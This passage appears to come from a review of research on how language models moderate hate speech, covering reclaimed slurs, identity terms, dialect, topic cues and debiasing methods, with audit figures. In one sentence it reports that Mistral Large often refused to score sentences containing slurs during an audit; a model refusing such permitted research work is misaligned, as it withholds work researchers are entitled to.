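Chance and Chang then tried what they call steering, using a new prompt that defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as expressing a low opinion of someone. F1 for reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildLlama. Gemma 2 changed more labels from wrong to right than from right to wrong for all three slurs, while most of the changes by Llama 3 and WildLlama were wrong.

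Besides defining terms, the new prompt instructed the model to assume that the author belonged to the group and to act as an expert in sociolinguistics. Stating the author's group membership may have helped as much as the definitions did. Moderators usually don't know whether a real post's author belongs to the group, so the improvement may not carry over to a platform.

Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but always answering "reclaimed" would score about 0.74, because most of the posts are reclaimed.

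| Posts | Fall in violation score, reclaimed | Fall in violation score, derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| N-word | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| B-word | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Chance and Chang conclude that the sentence made ShieldGemma more lenient without helping it tell reclaimed uses from attacks. This fits the results for the n-word and the b-word. Across all the posts, though, the score fell twice as far for reclaimed uses as for attacks, probably because the sentence worked better for the f-word. The sentence also made the model less likely to flag real attacks.

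The prompt had a more obvious effect on the models' explanations. With the basic prompt, the explanations cited details such as emojis, hashtags and an affectionate tone, but when the prompt included definitions, they repeated its wording. "Identity" became the most characteristic word in explanations of "reclaimed" verdicts for all three slurs, and "camaraderie" and "pride" also became common. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the prompt with definitions, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why the n-word was derogatory.

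Chance and Chang argue that definitions change how models justify decisions more than how they make them. Their evidence is suggestive, but it compares word frequencies with changes in labels, which have no common scale. Explanations also may not reveal how a model decides, so the new vocabulary in them doesn't show whether the models used the definitions.

The models also had to choose which of eight contexts each slur appeared in, including quotation, counter-speech, sarcasm and discussion of the word itself. This task is harder, so it better shows how much definitions can help. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

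| Model | Basic prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3 | 23% | 30% |
| WildLlama | 28% | 5% |

Most models improved, but even the best chose the annotators' context less than half the time. WildLlama began assigning nearly everything to three contexts. On the b-word, definitions lowered Gemma 2's accuracy from 41% to 23%. A platform that changes its policy text would therefore need to test the new wording on each model and each slur.

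### Slurs in friendly sentences

A larger audit, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 names for groups, including slurs, with about 55 hostile phrases, the words "all" or "some", and 70 optional calls to action. It also included about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences. The audit compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large) and Perspective.

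The systems disagreed widely about the hateful sentences. Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, and the standard deviation across systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed most when the attack contained a severe slur, with a standard deviation of only 0.09 to 0.12 for three of the slurs.

The positive sentences help separate the effect of style from that of identity terms. When they contained neutral group names, five systems gave them average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective gave about 0.1. In sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", the average score across all seven systems was 0.62 for the most severe anti-Black slur, 0.53 for an antisemitic slur and 0.52 for a homophobic one. Most of these systems had largely stopped treating a group's name as a sign of hate, at least in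 positive sentences, but slurs still had a large effect.

That effect isn't necessarily a fault. Fasching and Lelkes regard praise that contains a slur as implicit hate, since the word can demean the group regardless of the rest of the sentence. Claude scored such sentences about Black people from 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. The right score may depend on who wrote the sentence, which the text alone can't show. If the writer is an outsider, OpenAI's service may be giving too much weight to the friendly tone, which is itself a style cue. If the writer is Black, Claude may be giving too much weight to the slur.

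The same problem affects sentences without slurs. Mistral's service scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but many policies would treat such praise as a violation.

The study's prompts deliberately left out any definition of hate speech, so its results show which standard each model applies by default but not how well it follows a policy. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, which makes its averages less reliable.

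Dialect is another cue that can change a model's classification of a post. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma et al., 2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts, either stated or implied through dialect. This sometimes flipped the classifications of the four language models tested, at rates that varied with the ethnicity. Larger models were more stable. A stated ethnicity can be relevant when the post contains a reclaimed slur, but dialect is only weak evidence of who is speaking, so a flip caused by dialect is harder to defend.

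### Separating two kinds of wrong flag

The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024 do not use a policy written by the customer, so they provide a baseline for prompted models. The researchers swapped 34 pairs of neutral group names in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 real ones. The effects were largest for gay people, with sentences that named them scoring 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences about the dominant group.

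The researchers also sorted 928 wrong flags by apparent cause. The table groups their categories into errors on style and errors on identity terms.

| Service | Slurs, swearing, reclaimed words or dialect | Neutral or descriptive statements about a group | Counter-speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31% | 36% | 9% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 27% | 6% |
| Google | 10% | 53% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 29% | 36% | 7% |
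| Perspective | 34% | 22% | 9% |

Identity terms and style both commonly caused errors, so a service that stopped relying on identity terms would still wrongly flag a lot of text because of its style. Swearing by itself accounted for 2% to 6% of the errors, and slurs for between 5% (Google) and 23% (Perspective).

The percentages are shares of each service's own errors, and they depend on the test posts. Based on the published error rates, about 98% of Perspective's wrong flags came from HateXplain, whose harmless posts often contain rough language. About 78% of Google's came from HateXplain, and the rest came from ToxiGen, where slurs are rare. Part of the difference between the two services is therefore due to which dataset their wrong flags came from.

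### Wrong flags on comments without offensive words

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's errors on harmless comments. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the comments that contained insults, slurs or swearing. Then they asked GPT-4o either to say whether each comment was toxic or to rate its toxicity from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of comments it wrongly flagged, calculated from their counts.

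| Dataset | Question | With offensive words | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | Yes or no | 73% | 8% |
| IsHate | Rated 4 or 5 | 57% | 3% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Yes or no | 36% | 7% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Rated 4 or 5 | 18% | 2% |
| Civil Comments | Yes or no | 49% | 6% |
| Civil Comments | Rated 4 or 5 | 17% | 1% |

The IsHate figures exaggerate the problem. The dataset labels comments for hate speech, but GPT-4o was asked about toxicity, so it could correctly call an insult toxic and still be counted as wrong. Civil Comments is a fairer test because its labels do concern toxicity. On that dataset, GPT-4o was about nine times as likely to wrongly flag comments with offensive words as comments without them. Those comments may also have been closer to the borderline in other respects, so the ratio doesn't measure how much GPT-4o relied on the words. Ten other models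 tested on Civil Comments also had higher error rates on comments with offensive words, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same developer.

Wang and colleagues focused more on wrongly flagged comments without offensive words. These made up about 70% of GPT-4o's wrong flags on Civil Comments with the yes/no question, mainly because comments without offensive words were 21 times as numerous as comments with them. To find out what these errors had in common, they had three models describe who might have written each short comment and in what situation. They then measured how much closer the description was to various topics than the comment itself. The shift towards debate, conspiracy and politics was larger for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly passed ones.

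An imagined scene does not record how the model reached its verdict, so they then ran an experiment. They put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments and compared the results with those for a neutral introduction.

| Model | Neutral | Politician | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60% | 0.86% | 0.60% | 0.76% |
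| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.98% | 1.88% | 1.36% | 2.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.56% | 6.16% | 5.74% | 6.62% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the largest change amounts to 13 extra wrong flags in 5,000 comments. Topic can influence a verdict, but the effect here is small compared with the difference associated with offensive words. The introductions changed both the speaker and the topic, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

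### Newer models

Models released since these audits make fewer errors on simple tests. The four commercial models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 did well on HateCheck overall but still made errors on quoted and reclaimed slurs. Most HateCheck sentences are clearer than the posts in Chance and Chang's audit.

Models that reason before answering might apply a policy more carefully, but their reasoning is not always available to check. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether "Stop confusing liberals with facts" was toxic and requested a detailed summary of its reasoning, but the response did not include one.

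### Counterfactual prompts and further training

Some researchers have applied counterfactual methods to language models without retraining them. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) replace the group mentioned in a sentence with several others and ask a model for the probability that each version is hateful. If the probabilities vary too much, they prompt the model again, telling it to ignore the group and give nearly equal probabilities. They report smaller differences between groups and stable toxicity predictions.

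Their method decides when to send the second prompt by calculating a risk score for each sentence *n*:

$$R_n=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\min(\theta_n,\,0.25)}{0.25}+\frac{1}{2}\,\theta^E$$

Here *θ<sub>n</sub>* is the variance of the answers across groups for that sentence, and *θ<sup>E</sup>* is the average variance for each group across sentences, measured relative to a version that names no group. A score of 0.35 or more triggers the correction.

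As printed, this threshold is hard to reach. One of their examples of bias has probabilities of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for three groups, a variance of only about 0.006, which adds 0.013 to the score. Almost all of the remaining 0.34 would have to come from the second term, and that would require very large swings from one sentence to the next.

The measure of success is also generous, because it rewards equal numbers and the second prompt includes an explicit request for them. A model could give equal numbers without judging the sentence any better. The method addresses identity terms, not style.

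Other projects change the model itself. Demir, Shen and colleagues trained a language model on pairs of prompts that differed in race or gender, and the dialect study described earlier trained models to give the writers of matching tweets similar ratings. Neither trained a moderator on crude and polite versions of the same attack, or on harmless posts with and without slurs, so their results don't show whether such training would reduce reliance on style.

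Ordinary further training can even increase that reliance. Machlovi and colleagues trained SafePhi, a moderator based on Microsoft's Phi-4, on ten pooled datasets. One contains Reddit comments with slurs, and is apparently the same corpus in which Sheth and colleagues counted 38.6% of comments as hateful. Machlovi and colleagues labelled 98.2% of their version "unsafe", including non-derogatory uses and words that merely look like slurs. SafePhi had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the pooled test data, well above OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard. But the test labels follow the same rules as the training labels, so flagging nearly every slur raises a model's score on those comments.
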